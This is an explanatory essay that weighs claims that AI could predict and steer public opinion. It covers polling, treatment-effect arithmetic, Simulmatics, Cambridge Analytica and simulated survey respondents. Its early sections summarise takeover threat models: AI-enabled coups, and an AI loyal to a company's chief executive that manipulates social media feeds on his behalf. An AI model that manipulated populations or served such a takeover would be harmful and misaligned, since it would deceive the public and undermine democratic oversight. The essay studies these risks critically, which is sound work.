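# How well AI systems can predict and steer mass public opinion

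## The claim and the argument for it

Campaigns, governments and advertisers have long tried to learn what the public thinks and to change it, and AI systems now help with both. A language model, a program that has learned to write from a very large body of text, can answer a poll in the role of a particular voter. The same model, working as a chatbot, can argue with a real voter for as long as the voter wants to continue. Several people who write about the dangers of advanced AI think that whoever controls the systems of the coming years could model a whole population and persuade it of almost anything.

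Scholars have argued for centuries over what public opinion is, as Keeter, a survey adviser at the Pew Research Center, points out in his introduction to polling. Survey researchers define it narrowly as the distribution of answers that a defined population would give to a particular question at a particular time. They estimate it by asking a sample. If 40% of a town's adults favour a new tram line in March and 43% favour it in June, opinion on the tram has moved by three percentage points.

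### Who claims what

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, states the claim most boldly. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists propaganda among four ways powerful AI could help someone seize or keep power. By "powerful AI" he means systems more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running in millions of copies, which is well beyond the chatbots of early 2026. His argument starts with those chatbots. Some people form romantic attachments to them, and some develop delusions over long conversations, a pattern called "AI psychosis". He thinks much stronger systems that shared people's daily lives, and could "model and influence them over months or years", would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". He worries about TikTok as a channel for Chinese propaganda, and thinks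 a personal AI agent that had gathered information about its user for years would be dramatically more powerful.

Governments are the obvious users of such a tool, but Amodei also names his own industry. AI companies reach tens or hundreds of millions of people daily, and could "use their AI products to brainwash their massive consumer user base". The essay opens with a general caveat, "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", which is slightly at odds with the phrase "would likely be capable" in the propaganda passage. His evidence also falls somewhat short of his conclusion. Attachments and delusions show that chatbots can affect some users deeply in ways nobody intended, but not that someone could use them to bring most people to a chosen belief.

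Daniel Kokotajlo described the mechanism in more detail five years earlier, with a much milder forecast. In *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a post he labels as speculation, he expects "gradual and slow" progress, better defences, and an overall shift that "isn't huge". He still worries, because even a small decline in a society's ability to reason together would make it worse at noticing and solving its other problems, and because he has not ruled out the extreme cases.

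The full text, which the Center on Long-Term Risk publishes, describes several kinds of tool: analysers that test and target content, feeds that select people's news, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation. Kokotajlo argues that many persuasion strategies work only after long refinement on a particular sort of person. Human persuaders never have the data or the time for that, he says, but a system with access to millions of conversations has both. He imagines a system that has found an argument which leaves 90% of a certain demographic flustered. If the system then sympathises and changes the subject, half of them go along with a related argument a week later, against a baseline of 10%. He invented these figures, but the example shows that the tool would need to know how people react at each step, as well as what they think.

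In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argues that an AI people talked to every day could have a large effect on their views, even if it argued no better than the best human. Barnes grants that the evidence for existing persuasion techniques is mixed, and that there should be few easy tricks left to find, because people who were easy for strangers to manipulate would have fared badly during human evolution. But human persuaders can give very little time to each person. Friends and partners, who have the time, probably influence people's views much more than campaigns do.

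Barnes also says what she would count as success, which few others do:

- Highly competent persuasion: people learn beforehand that an AI may lie to them or manipulate them, talk to it for as long as they like, and about half come away trusting it above their other sources for the next few days.
- A companion: after some months about half of users have an emotional bond with the AI, and it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, with its controller choosing the opinions.
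- An assistant: about half of users turn to the AI before their friends on questions they cannot check, and let it filter their news.

She gave the first a 15% chance of becoming technically possible early enough to matter, and each of the others a 30% chance. By early enough, she means at least a year or so before AI can carry out long-range strategic plans. She calls these "very made-up numbers". Overall, she rates the threat at perhaps a tenth of the more standard one, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

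*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, lists persuasion with weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence as abilities that a few company executives or officials might come to hold exclusively. The exclusivity matters more to the argument than the abilities do, since Forethought accepts that different actors could keep each other in check if everyone had them. One illustrative scenario has a head of state whose party wins "landslide electoral victories through perfectly calibrated messaging and targeted influence campaigns". He also spies on the public, prosecutes opponents selectively and stages a cyberattack to justify emergency powers, and the scenario doesn't indicate how much of his success the messages alone would explain.

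AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* reaches the same outcome in a different way. An AI loyal to one executive runs the algorithms of most social media sites, promotes favourable stories about him and buries the others, and hardly needs to argue with anyone. The story assumes that a single company has a commanding lead, and AI Futures Project grants that several close rivals would make the plot harder. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* leaves out the public and says the leaders of AI companies would be "the first and most obvious targets". That may well be the simpler plot, but it is a claim about a handful of people, so evidence about mass opinion has little bearing on it.

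### Three versions and five premises

The claim has three versions, which are easy to confuse. In the weak version, AI becomes one more useful campaign tool, like the focus group. In the middle version, whoever controls the best system can decide close elections. In the strong version, the controller can set what a population believes. Amodei's passage on propaganda describes the strong version, and Forethought's head of state ends up near it. Kokotajlo's forecast lies towards the weak end, although he thinks a tool that made someone's ideas spread 10% better would already be "a big deal". In Barnes's central scenario, authoritarian states gain significantly more control over their people, while democracies become more polarised and a small percentage of their citizens pick up strange beliefs.

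Behind the strong version stands an argument with five premises, which its proponents seldom set out together:

1. AI can predict what a population thinks.
2. It can predict who will respond to which message.
3. Its messages move those who receive them far more than existing persuasion does.
4. Enough people receive them.
5. The shifts last and lead to action, and opponents do not cancel them.

Amodei asserts the first in a passage on surveillance, where a powerful AI reads billions of conversations, gauges public sentiment and detects pockets of disloyalty as they form. Kokotajlo's imagined tool is an example of the second. The two abilities are separate, because knowing exactly what people think today is not enough to predict how a message will affect them tomorrow. On the fourth, these writers mostly point to products that people already use willingly, such as assistants, companions and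 feeds.

The fifth premise combines three claims, which have not been thought through equally well: that the effects last, that they change what people do, and that opponents don't cancel them out. Barnes suggests that an AI need not convert people permanently in one go if it can get them to trust it and come back before the effect wears off. She is more doubtful about action. Some professed beliefs mainly signal group membership, and she suspects that these are both easier to change and less consequential, though surveys count them like any others. Kokotajlo concedes that the balance between ideologies might not change if all of them had equally powerful tools, but he expects access to be unequal. Amodei argues that defences will work only for those who have comparably powerful AI. He thinks even a balance between states would not protect citizens, because each state could still use its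 AI on its own population, which would have none.

The weak version of the claim hardly depends on the five premises. Even if all five are false, AI is useful to a campaign that can use it to produce leaflets of the usual quality at a tenth of the usual price.

The middle version needs the last three, in modest form. Suppose a party is about to lose by 49.5% to 50.5%. It must win over slightly more than one voter in two hundred. If a message converts three in every hundred people who receive it, it must reach a little over a sixth of the electorate. The effect has to last only until polling day, and the other side must not be doing the same thing equally well. A weaker message must reach more people, and one that shifts the vote by half a point among those who receive it would have to reach practically everyone. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the journal *Nature*, puts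 the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, but notes that shifts of that size can matter a great deal in close races.

The arithmetic supports the strong version much less well. If every adult in a country received the three-in-a-hundred message, a belief held by 30% would become one held by 33%. A controller who wants 80% needs an effect about seventeen times as large, or many smaller effects that add up, which is presumably why Amodei writes of months and years. The strong version depends most on whether those effects do add up, and an experiment with a single conversation cannot settle that. Persuasiveness alone would not be enough either. Public opinion would stay roughly the same if only one adult in fifty used an irresistible chatbot, if its effects faded within a week, or if an equally persuasive chatbot argued the other side.

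Without the first two premises, a controller could influence public opinion but would have no good way to steer it. The controller could try messages and watch what happens, which is a fair reason to doubt that much foresight is needed. But watching what happens across a population is the first premise, and the power that Amodei and Kokotajlo describe comes from fitting the message to the person, which is the second.

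### How to read the numbers

Three of the premises concern effects. *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, EGAP's guide for researchers who run experiments, defines the treatment effect for one person as the difference between that person's outcome with the treatment and without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, but researchers can estimate the average effect over many people if they assign the treatment at random.

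Suppose 1,000 voters in the town with the tram line join a trial. A lottery picks 500, who get a link to a chatbot that argues for the tram. The other 500, the control group, get nothing. This random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A week later the researchers ask all 1,000 how they would vote. In the control group 200 say yes, or 40%, and in the chatbot group 215 do, or 43%. The estimated treatment effect is three percentage points. A press release could also truthfully call this a 7.5% rise, since 215 is 7.5% more than 200. If the researchers had instead compared the same people before and after, without a control group, they would have attributed to the chatbot any change in opinion caused by other events in town that week.

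Now suppose only 250 of the 500 opened the link. The three-point effect is then an intent-to-treat effect, the average over everyone the lottery picked, including those who never opened the link. If an unopened link had no effect, all 15 extra supporters came from the 250 who talked to the chatbot, and the effect among them was six points. Both figures are correct, but a campaign that can send links and cannot make people open them will get the three-point effect.

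A trial of this size would not prove much. Two groups of 500 will differ by three points or more about one time in three even when the message has no effect. Researchers would need about 4,000 people in each group to reliably detect a true three-point effect.

In many experiments, people give a rating instead of a vote. Suppose people in the trial also rated the tram from 0 to 100, and the average rating was 48 without the chatbot and 50 with it. To compare this with a study that used a seven-point scale, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If the standard deviation is 25, the effect is 2/25, or 0.08 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.75, the same effect would be 0.14 points.

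Points on a rating scale differ from points of vote share, but reports of chatbot experiments make them easy to confuse. If every voter in the town moves four points towards the tram, and people vote yes once they pass 50, only those who began between 46 and 50 change their vote. Someone who goes from 20 to 24 still votes no, and someone who goes from 80 to 84 was already voting yes. If the people who switch make up 2% of voters, the vote moves by two percentage points. If opinion is concentrated around the middle and they make up 8%, it moves by eight. An average shift of four points can also hide very different patterns, such as one voter in ten moving forty points while the rest don't move.

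In an experiment before the 2024 American presidential election, participants talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Participants also said how they would vote if the election were that day. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share choosing her by 2.13 percentage points, an effect that did not differ significantly between her supporters and Trump's. The pro-Trump chatbot raised his share by 1.41 percentage points.

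Even these figures depend on which groups are compared. Comparing the two chatbot groups measures the difference between hearing the case for a candidate and hearing the case against. Lin and colleagues found a difference of 3.06 points in the Harris vote and 2.22 in the Trump vote, and between about six and ten points in their Canadian and Polish experiments. All these figures describe what people who had agreed to take part said they would do just after talking with a chatbot.

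## Computer models of the public before language models

The first of the five premises is about predicting what a population thinks. People have tried to do this with computers almost since computers first went on sale. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023), a review of research that uses language models to stand in for groups of people, traces the idea to the American presidential election of 1960 and a program that a magazine named the "People Machine". The record of that program and its successors shows fairly well which predictions about the public come true.

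### The election model of 1960

Edward Greenfield, an advertising man who had worked for the Democrats, opened the Simulmatics Corporation in New York in February 1959. The company's founders hoped that with enough data and good code, they might one day simulate every human mind and direct it with "targeted messages as unerring as missiles", according to History News Network's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, an extract from an article by the historian Jill Lepore. Amodei fears much the same thing. The company actually built a large table of old poll results, with rules for adjusting them.

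The MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool led the work. His team collected Gallup and Roper polls going back to 1952. The polls contained about 100,000 interviews according to The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*, a review of Lepore's book on the company, and 130,000 according to a blog post, Chicago Boyz's *Summer Rerun* (2018). The team sorted the respondents into 480 types by region, size of city, sex, race, social class, party and religion. One type was poorer Protestant women in the rural Midwest. A single national poll of 1,500 people would have averaged about three people per type, too few to learn anything from, while the pooled polls averaged more than 200.

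Answers from 1952 are a guide to 1960 only if similar people keep giving similar answers. Charles Hermann, who wrote the politics section of *Simulation*, an encyclopedia entry by Newell, Simon and colleagues, thought American political attitudes were stable enough for that. The polls had also asked different questions, so the team grouped them into 52 clusters. Some covered past votes and the intention to vote, and others covered opinions on issues such as McCarthyism and the hydrogen bomb. The result was a table with 480 rows and 52 columns.

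The table described the past, so to make a prediction the team had to write a rule for how each type of voter would react to an issue. In 1960 the issue was religion, because Kennedy was a Catholic and many Protestants did not want a Catholic president. Pool's team assumed that the voters who changed their vote would be those whose party and religion pulled them in opposite directions, which political scientists call cross-pressure. Protestant Republicans had no such conflict, so the team expected them to vote as they had in 1956. It expected Kennedy to lose the Protestant Democrats who, judging by old polls, would not vote for a Catholic, and to gain some Catholic Republicans.

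The last step combined the voter types in each state into a forecast of its vote. Suppose 20% of a type of Catholic Republicans voted Democratic in 1956, and the rule moves a quarter of the other 80% to Kennedy. He then gets 40% of that type. If the type makes up a tenth of a state's voters, it adds four percentage points to his total there. Adding up all the types gives the state's forecast, even if hardly anyone there has ever answered a poll. The method assumes that people of the same type vote alike anywhere in the region. Pollsters still use a refined version, called multilevel regression and poststratification, to estimate opinion in small areas.

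### How well it worked, and whether anyone used it

According to the makers' own figures, which Hermann reports, the model's 1960 ranking of the states outside the South had a correlation of 0.82 with Kennedy's vote. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Squaring 0.82 gives 0.67, so the model accounted for about two thirds of the variation between states. In 1964, with rules based mainly on civil rights, nuclear responsibility and social welfare, the model's estimates of Lyndon Johnson's share had a correlation of 0.90 with the result.

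These are good figures, but a correlation doesn't measure whether the overall level of predicted support was right. If the model had put Kennedy ten points too high in every state, the correlation would have been the same. Kennedy won the national vote by less than 0.2 percentage points. The model was a decent guide to where he would do well, which is useful for deciding where to campaign, but a correlation of 0.82 is not evidence that it could have predicted the winner.

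Pool and his colleague Robert Abelson compared the model with ordinary polling in *The Simulmatics Project* (1961). The polls on Kennedy and Nixon available when they ran it, in August 1960, had a correlation of only 0.53 with the state results. The model did better, even though its political data ended in October 1958. Its success probably came mostly from one correct assumption, that religion would matter much more in 1960 than in 1956. The 1960 rules used two of the seven traits, religion and party, and the 1964 simulation relied mainly on three of the 52 clusters. A hand calculation from the 1956 results and each state's Catholic and Protestant populations might have done nearly as well. The 1956 results were also a biased starting point. *Election Simulation* (1965) points out that Eisenhower won in a landslide that year, so the rule for Protestant Republicans had an attraction to the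 Republican candidate built into it.

Simulmatics advised Kennedy to confront the religious issue openly, reasoning that he had already lost most of the votes that anti-Catholic feeling could cost him. According to Chicago Boyz, the company predicted that this would lose him eleven states with 122 electoral votes and win him six with 132, a net gain of ten votes. Since the six states averaged 22 votes each, a mistake about one of them could have turned the gain into a loss.

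Less than three weeks after Robert Kennedy received the report, his brother spoke about his faith to ministers in Houston. The campaign's spokesman later said "We did not use the machine", but Lepore found that the campaign had decided to publicly deny using it, so his statement is weak evidence. Thomas Morgan, who wrote the magazine article that made the company famous, is a better source. He was a friend of Greenfield's, had edited reports for the company and later ran its public relations, so he had every reason to exaggerate its influence. Yet he concluded that the simulation had at most given "some psychological support" to strategists who already agreed with it (quoted in Digital Trends' *The birth of big data*). Lepore also thinks that much of the advice was common wisdom among Kennedy's advisers.

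### Vietnam and the riots

Simulmatics then sold predictions about problems on which it had much less information. The New York Times hired it to interpret the 1964 election returns as they came in, but cancelled the contract after faulty trials. The Pentagon remained a customer for longer. Spicer (2020) writes in *The People Machine* that the company earned money from defence contracts in most years, some of it for scanning foreign news media for words that might indicate a coming revolution.

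In South Vietnam the company was to study what villagers thought and how to win them over. It sent American staff who did not speak Vietnamese and had local interpreters read out long questionnaires written in English, which made little sense in translation. One aim was to find out how television sets changed attitudes in the villages, but Digital Trends reports that nobody explained this to the interpreters. The Defense Department closed the project in 1967. A language model could have fixed the translation, but villagers in a war zone would still have had little reason to tell strangers what they thought.

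The same year the company tried to forecast riots in Rochester, New York. According to The New Republic, it made "an unqualified prediction of violence" for about 11 p.m. on Sunday, July 23. Simulmatics insisted that the riot had happened and that the police presence had defused it, which would be hard to disprove whatever took place that night. Showing that the method worked at all would take many such forecasts, including forecasts of quiet nights. In 1960 the company had eight years of polls, a choice between two candidates and an official count to check its predictions against. It had nothing comparable in Saigon or Rochester, and it went bankrupt in 1970.

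### Cambridge Analytica

The British firm Cambridge Analytica revived the idea in the 2010s, modeling individuals instead of types. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told a conference in 2016 that the firm had a model that predicted the personality of every adult in the United States. He said campaigns could then send anxious people one advertisement and sociable people another. Trials of personality-matched advertising test whether such targeting works, but not whether the firm could identify who was anxious.

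Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had supplied much of the data. A few hundred thousand people took a personality test through his Facebook app, which also collected information about their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The method identified which Facebook "likes" went with which test scores, then used those links to estimate scores for people who had never taken the test.

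The firm's claims had some basis in real research. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used likes from about 58,000 volunteers to predict their traits. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which about 85% of the time. It was much worse at predicting personality, with correlations between predicted and measured traits of about 0.3 to 0.4. At 0.3, the prediction accounts for only 9% of the differences between people. This weakens the firm's sales pitch, since likes revealed people's party far better than their anxieties, and American campaigns can often look up a voter's party registration anyway.

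The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, seized the firm's servers and reported her final conclusions to Parliament in October 2020. She found that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and widely available software. Its claim to hold over 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans appeared to be exaggerated. The models had some success with the people whose data had been used to build them, but were probably much less accurate out of sample, that is, for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff had doubts too.

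Kogan wrote in 2018 that his predictions were six times as likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong as to get all five right. He was defending himself and had an interest in making the data look useless, but the Commissioner's findings give his claim some support. She also found no involvement by the firm in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries, although Lepore and many others name the Leave side among its customers. Her investigation was about data, and it did not measure whether any advertisement changed a vote.

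### Two public tests

Companies that sell predictions rarely publish their failures, but two groups of academics have run open competitions in which the organisers hold the answers and count every entry, including those that fail.

The first, the Fragile Families Challenge, tested predictions of people's lives rather than their opinions. Researchers had followed several thousand American families from a child's birth, around 2000, and had collected almost 13,000 variables on them by the time the child was nine. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave these data for 4,242 families to 160 teams, as they report in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). The teams had to predict six outcomes for each family when the child was fifteen, including school grades, eviction and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. They could see the outcomes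 for half the families and had to predict the rest.

The organisers scored the entries on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Many teams used machine learning with thousands of variables, but they did only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables that an expert had picked. The entries' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so the teams were generally wrong about the same families.

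This applies only partly to opinion. Forecasting six years ahead is harder than estimating what someone thinks today, and a person's party predicts their politics better than anything in the Fragile Families data predicted eviction. Errors about individuals can also cancel out in a group, so a model that is wrong about most people in a town may still get the town's average nearly right, which is all the first premise requires. The result is a bigger problem for predicting each citizen separately, as Nix said he could. It also gives reason to doubt that more variables always improve predictions.

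In the second competition, described in *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative asked teams of social scientists to forecast trends across American society month by month for a year, starting in May 2020. The trends included support for the two parties, political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. Each team received a little over three years of past data. In the first round 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts, and six months later 120 teams submitted or updated 546.

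On average, the experts did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public, or than simple statistical rules such as taking the historical mean or assuming that next month will be like this one. Teams did better if they knew the particular subject, relied on past data and kept their models simple. The result doesn't establish a limit on what AI could do, because the forecasters were human and the year was unusually hard, with a pandemic, nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd and a disputed election. But it does show why a good record in describing opinion can mislead. Most opinions change slowly, which let Pool use polls from 1952 but also makes "no change" a very hard forecast to beat. Campaigns and governments would pay to know about the changes, which the experts failed to predict.

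### Why more knowledge of people may not be enough

One explanation is that people respond to each other. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), usually known as the Music Lab experiment. Their website let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs, started with zero downloads and had, on average, the same kind of people.

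The eight worlds ended up with different hits, which suggests that popularity did not depend only on the songs and people's tastes. A song called "Lockdown" came 26th among the participants who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. The gap between hits and flops was also wider where people could see each other's choices. Both this gap and the differences between worlds grew when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. A few early downloads, made more or less by chance, attracted later ones. The best songs seldom did very badly and the worst seldom did very well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere.

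The experiment is important for the first premise because better data on the participants would not have solved the problem. A perfect record of everyone's taste on the first day would have been the same for all eight worlds, so it would have predicted the same ranking in each.

*Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization* (2019), by Macy, Deri and colleagues, found a similar effect in politics, even though political choices are very different from choosing free songs to download. The study asked Democrats and Republicans about issues on which the parties had no settled position. In some worlds, participants could see which party's supporters had agreed so far. In those worlds, the parties split on many of the issues, but which party took which side differed from one world to the next. This probably would not happen with abortion or taxes, where people already know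 what their side thinks. The effect matters most for new issues, where old polls help least.

Some of the failures since 1960 came from poor data and crude methods, which AI may well fix. Pool's team had to write its rules by hand and wait years for enough interviews. A language model can read what people write in their own words, in any language, and look for patterns that nobody thought to ask about. Polls of simulated respondents are the most direct test of how much this improves predictions. Even the Fragile Families result leaves some room for improvement, because with three times as many variables as families, the teams could easily mistake coincidences for patterns. Data on millions of people would reduce that problem.

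AI can do little to account for events that have not happened yet, or for small early differences that grow as people copy each other. Opponents also make prediction harder, because a rival campaign that learns of a forecast may change its plans in response. Weather forecasting, to which Simulmatics employees liked to compare their work, does not have this problem.

The practical way around these limits is to forecast less far ahead. A government that could read its citizens' messages every day, as in Amodei's passage on surveillance, would not need to predict their opinions months in advance, because it could keep updating its forecast. It could also try several messages and back the one that caught on, which takes little foresight. Salganik and Watts later showed some visitors to the music site a false popularity ranking that reversed the true order. This made many unpopular songs more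 popular, although the best songs gradually recovered. So whoever controls what people see may still be able to influence a process that is hard to predict from outside.

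## Polling simulated people

Simulmatics needed hand-written rules to get from old polls to a new issue, but a language model can answer any question directly. If someone describes a poorer Protestant woman in the rural Midwest and asks what she thinks of a new tram line, the model will answer for her, even if no pollster has ever asked such a woman about trams. Researchers call this a simulated or synthetic respondent, and a large group of them a silicon sample. Companies already sell polls of simulated respondents, and several research groups have compared their answers with real people's.

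### How a simulated poll works

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. To make it answer as a person, the pollster writes a profile, such as "You are a 34-year-old nurse. You rent a flat near the station and did not vote in the last local election." The pollster then asks whether she favours the tram line, with "yes" and "no" as the answer options. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 62% and "no" 38%. The pollster can let the model pick one answer and record it as the nurse's opinion, or can keep the probability and count her as 0.62 of a supporter. This choice can change the results a good deal.

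The pollster then does the same with hundreds or thousands of other profiles and weights the answers to match the population. Suppose half the profiles in the tram poll are young renters, 60% of whom say yes, and half are older homeowners, 35% of whom say yes. The plain average is 47.5%. But if renters make up only 30% of the town's adults, the right estimate is 0.3 × 60 plus 0.7 × 35, or 42.5%. Pollsters weight human samples for the same reason, since some groups are more likely to answer surveys than others. For a whole country, they use a large table showing the number of people in each combination of age, sex, education, region and so on.

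The nurse in this example is invented, which doesn't matter as long as the answers for people like her are right on average. A digital twin, by contrast, is based on one real person. Sleegers, in *Synthetic respondents*, describes this as the difference between simulating a group and predicting an individual. The prompt for a twin contains what the person has said before, sometimes hundreds of survey answers, and researchers check whether the twin answers further questions the same way the person does. Gallup, which is exploring the method, interviews members of its American panel in depth and builds its simulated respondents from the interviews and ordinary survey answers. Twins of a representative sample can also serve as a poll.

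### The first results

Argyle, Busby and colleagues started this line of research with *Out of One, Many* (2023). They turned real participants' answers to the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, into short first-person descriptions. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, then completed a sentence about how each person had voted. Its choices correlated with the real votes at 0.90 to 0.94, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on synthetic consumer panels.

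This impressed many social scientists, but the descriptions included the person's party and ideology. Roughly nine in ten Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so simply predicting that they would do so would have been nearly as accurate for those voters. The result showed that GPT-3 had learned the connection between party and vote from its training text. It didn't show how well the model would predict answers to questions less closely tied to party.

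In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers to Pew survey questions on a wide range of topics with those of Americans. The models' answers differed considerably from those of most American groups, and instructing a model to answer as a member of a particular group narrowed the gap only a little. Some models also gave the same answer to a question almost every time, and one model's answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

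Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data?*, had ChatGPT adopt the profiles of real election-study participants and rate their feelings towards various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but the simulated ratings varied far less. If real ratings of a proposed tram line run from 0 to 100 and the simulated ones all lie between 40 and 55, a campaign relying on the simulation may get the average right but badly misjudge how many people are close to changing their vote. The simulated data also gave unreliable estimates of how strongly each trait went with each rating, with 48% differing significantly from the estimates for the human data.

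They also found that the same prompt gave different results over three months, presumably because OpenAI had updated the model. In a human poll, a change over that time may mean that people's opinions have changed. A model's results can also shift without an update, because they depend on how the prompt is laid out. When Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) gave models the same information about each respondent in a different order, some of the overall results moved by ten percentage points or more.

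### A test on elections that had not happened

In all these comparisons, a good score may come from memorization, because the news articles in a model's training data cover past elections and published polls. The polling company Verasight avoided this problem in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* by fixing its forecasts for 14 competitive races five weeks before the vote, when there were no results to memorize.

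For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 profiles from a table with 21 million combinations of characteristics. It had adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol, one of OpenAI's most advanced models, then estimated the probability that each simulated person would vote for each candidate.

Verasight scored the forecasts by root-mean-square error. To calculate it, one squares the error in each race, averages the squares and takes the square root. Three invented races show how this works:

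| Race | Forecast | Result | Error in points | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Democrat by 1 | Democrat by 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | Republican by 2 | Democrat by 2 | 4 | 16 |
| C | Democrat by 14 | Democrat by 2 | 12 | 144 |

The squares average 54.7, and the square root of that is 7.4. This is higher than the plain average of the errors, which is 6, because squaring gives extra weight to a big miss like race C. Counting correct winners is a cruder test, because the forecast had the right winner in race C despite the big miss, and the wrong one in race B, where it was off by only four points. The errors are in the margin between two candidates, so if one candidate's share is four points too high and the other's is four too low, the error is eight points.

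The simulated polls had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of human polls from the same day. They had the right winner in 9 of 14 races, and the polling averages did in 10. A difference of one race is too small to rank the two methods, and even the gap in error could depend on a few contests. Verasight sells surveys of humans, so it benefits when simulated ones do badly. It couldn't adjust its forecasts after the votes were counted, but a company that sells simulations might have built a better system.

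Most of the difference came from a tilt towards the Republicans. The simulated polls were 5.7 points too Republican on average and the human polls 3.8. Without those average tilts, the errors would be about 6.0 and 5.1 points. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that human polls in general understated the Democrats that year. The simulated polls had an additional source of this bias, because their profiles matched the electorate of 2024, when Trump won. The profiles gave the model each state's usual partisan balance, but the model still had to infer who had changed sides since.

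The errors fit that explanation. They were largest among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, the groups for which party and past votes are least informative. Campaigns usually spend their money on these same groups.

### One very good forecast

Simulated polls became better known after the startup Aaru successfully predicted the 2024 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York, in which George Latimer beat the incumbent, Jamaal Bowman. The news site Semafor reported that Aaru came within 371 votes of the result, about half a percent of the votes cast. That November, Aaru's simulation of the presidential election had Kamala Harris narrowly ahead, but Donald Trump won.

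The second forecast was not especially bad, since most polls of real people also showed a close race. But the first is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Anyone simulating the primary could have read a public Emerson College poll from earlier that June, which had Latimer 17 points ahead, almost exactly his final lead. The forecast may also have been lucky, since a method with a typical error of eight points will land within half a point of the true margin in about one race in twenty. If twenty startups each simulate one election with such a method, at least one will probably come that close, and those that miss have no reason to publicize their results.

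A company could settle the matter by publishing its forecasts for every race in advance. Funding for such a test is plentiful. TechCrunch reported in 2026 that Simile, a startup that sells simulated users, had raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion.

### Too much difference between groups, or too little

Verasight considers elections close to a best case for simulated polls, because party predicts votes so well. The Pew Research Center tried digital twins on a broader set of survey questions, including topical ones and tests of factual knowledge. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, writes that the twins did "a poor job of estimating the public mood", with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The results also changed with the AI model. In an earlier Verasight comparison, quoted by FlowingData, the error on Trump's approval and on which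 party people would vote for ranged from 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. Pew, too, surveys humans, and says that speaking to the public is essential to measuring its opinion.

Pew and Verasight disagree on how simulated respondents distort the differences between demographic groups. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents in Pew's study exaggerated these differences and made some answers look nearly universal. In Verasight's study, most differences went in the right direction but were too small.

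Both could be right, because the two designs differ in ways that would produce different results. One likely cause is how the pollster records an answer. Suppose that 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats oppose the tram line, and that the model estimates both figures correctly. If each simulated person gives the most likely answer, every Republican opposes the tram and every Democrat supports it, so the gap grows from 20 points to 100. If the pollster instead keeps the probabilities, as Verasight did, and the model's estimates are slightly too close to 50%, at 55% and 45%, the gap shrinks to 10 points. Pew's nearly universal answers are what one would expect if most of its twins gave the most likely answer for someone with their profile.

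*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a related problem, over-determination, arguing that the profile determines a simulated person's answer too completely. Real people are less consistent; many Republicans, for example, like trams for reasons that no profile mentions.

The choice of questions probably also affects whether a simulation exaggerates or understates differences between groups. Black and white Americans, or Democrats and Republicans, vote so differently that a simulation can understate the gap much more than it can exaggerate it. On most other questions the groups differ much less, so stereotypes can exaggerate the gap more. For people without a clear party, such as the young or independents, a model has little information and tends to predict close to 50%, which makes them look more evenly divided than they are.

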